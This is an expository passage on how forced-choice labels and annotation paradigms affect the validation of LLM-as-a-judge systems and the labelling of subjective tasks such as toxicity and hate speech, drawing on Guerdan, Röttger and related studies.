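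Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested how much a forced choice could distort the selection of a judge. They used nine models and 11 rating tasks, including SummEval and QAGS. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels sometimes performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing sets of reasonable labels.

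An earlier version of the study tested eight models. On toxicity ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against the forced-choice labels and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the comparison allowed for several reasonable labels, Mistral Small ranked first.

Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human side of that comparison. The datasets contained only forced choices, so they tried different assumptions about how often a rater who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The results show that forced choices can seriously mislead researchers, but not how often this happens. For existing datasets, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer on a small subset. In their simulations, 100 items were enough to correct most of the problem.

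The judge's label in the invented example counts as right if the scoring rule accepts either label, but wrong if the judge could have answered "both defensible" and didn't. The main objection to offering a "both defensible" option is that raters may use it to avoid difficult decisions.

Guerdan and colleagues see an advantage in letting whoever uses the labels make the choice. A moderator could remove every comment that is toxic on any reasonable reading, while a researcher estimating how common toxicity is could count only the clear cases.

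### Instructions or readers

Some tasks still require one label, and one position is that the instructions should decide it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this *prescriptive* annotation, in which annotators apply the one belief set out in the guidelines, whatever their own opinion. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators give their own opinions, as in a survey.

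To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, which left little room for raters' backgrounds to affect the labels. The short definition didn't help. Written guidelines also let people see and challenge the belief behind a label. If a platform removes posts under a published policy, its annotators should presumably apply that policy rather than their own views.

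High agreement shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were right. Whoever wrote them chose which belief to include, and may have ignored the people it affects most. Guidelines also have gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a competition on detecting polarization in online posts, standardised its guidelines across languages, but reports that cultural and political context still influenced how annotators interpreted them, especially in languages with lower agreement. It didn't compare different guidelines, so more detailed ones might have narrowed the differences.

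The other position is that the affected readers should decide, because members of a targeted group may recognise an insult that others miss. Gordon and colleagues argue that some disagreements between groups are irreconcilable, so any single label favours one group over another, and the people building a system should openly choose which. Ten of the sixteen moderators gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted.

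Members of such a group can also disagree with each other, as the LGBTQIA+, Black and women raters did over reclaimed slurs, so choosing the affected readers doesn't always produce a clear label. Research on predicting their votes doesn't settle who should decide, either. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness evaluations in this field are descriptive and don't define a fair result.

The final label should follow the annotation instructions if it records whether a text breaks a rule, and readers' judgments if it records how they will respond to the text. Affected readers can also help write the guidelines that annotators then apply.

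The argument for relying on instructions is stronger for factual consistency. A developer can settle the example of the golfer's green jacket by deciding whether outside knowledge counts. But unless the guidelines also cover how to treat ambiguous grammar, an indecisive label fits the sentence about the Xiamen plant better than a label based on either reading.

Röttger and colleagues warn against using annotators who neither apply one stated belief nor represent a defined group. The two adjudicators in the study by Atasoy and colleagues were close to this, because they relied on their own definitions and nobody had chosen them to represent the summaries' readers. When they disagreed about an ambiguous summary, they had no agreed standard for deciding whether either had made a mistake.
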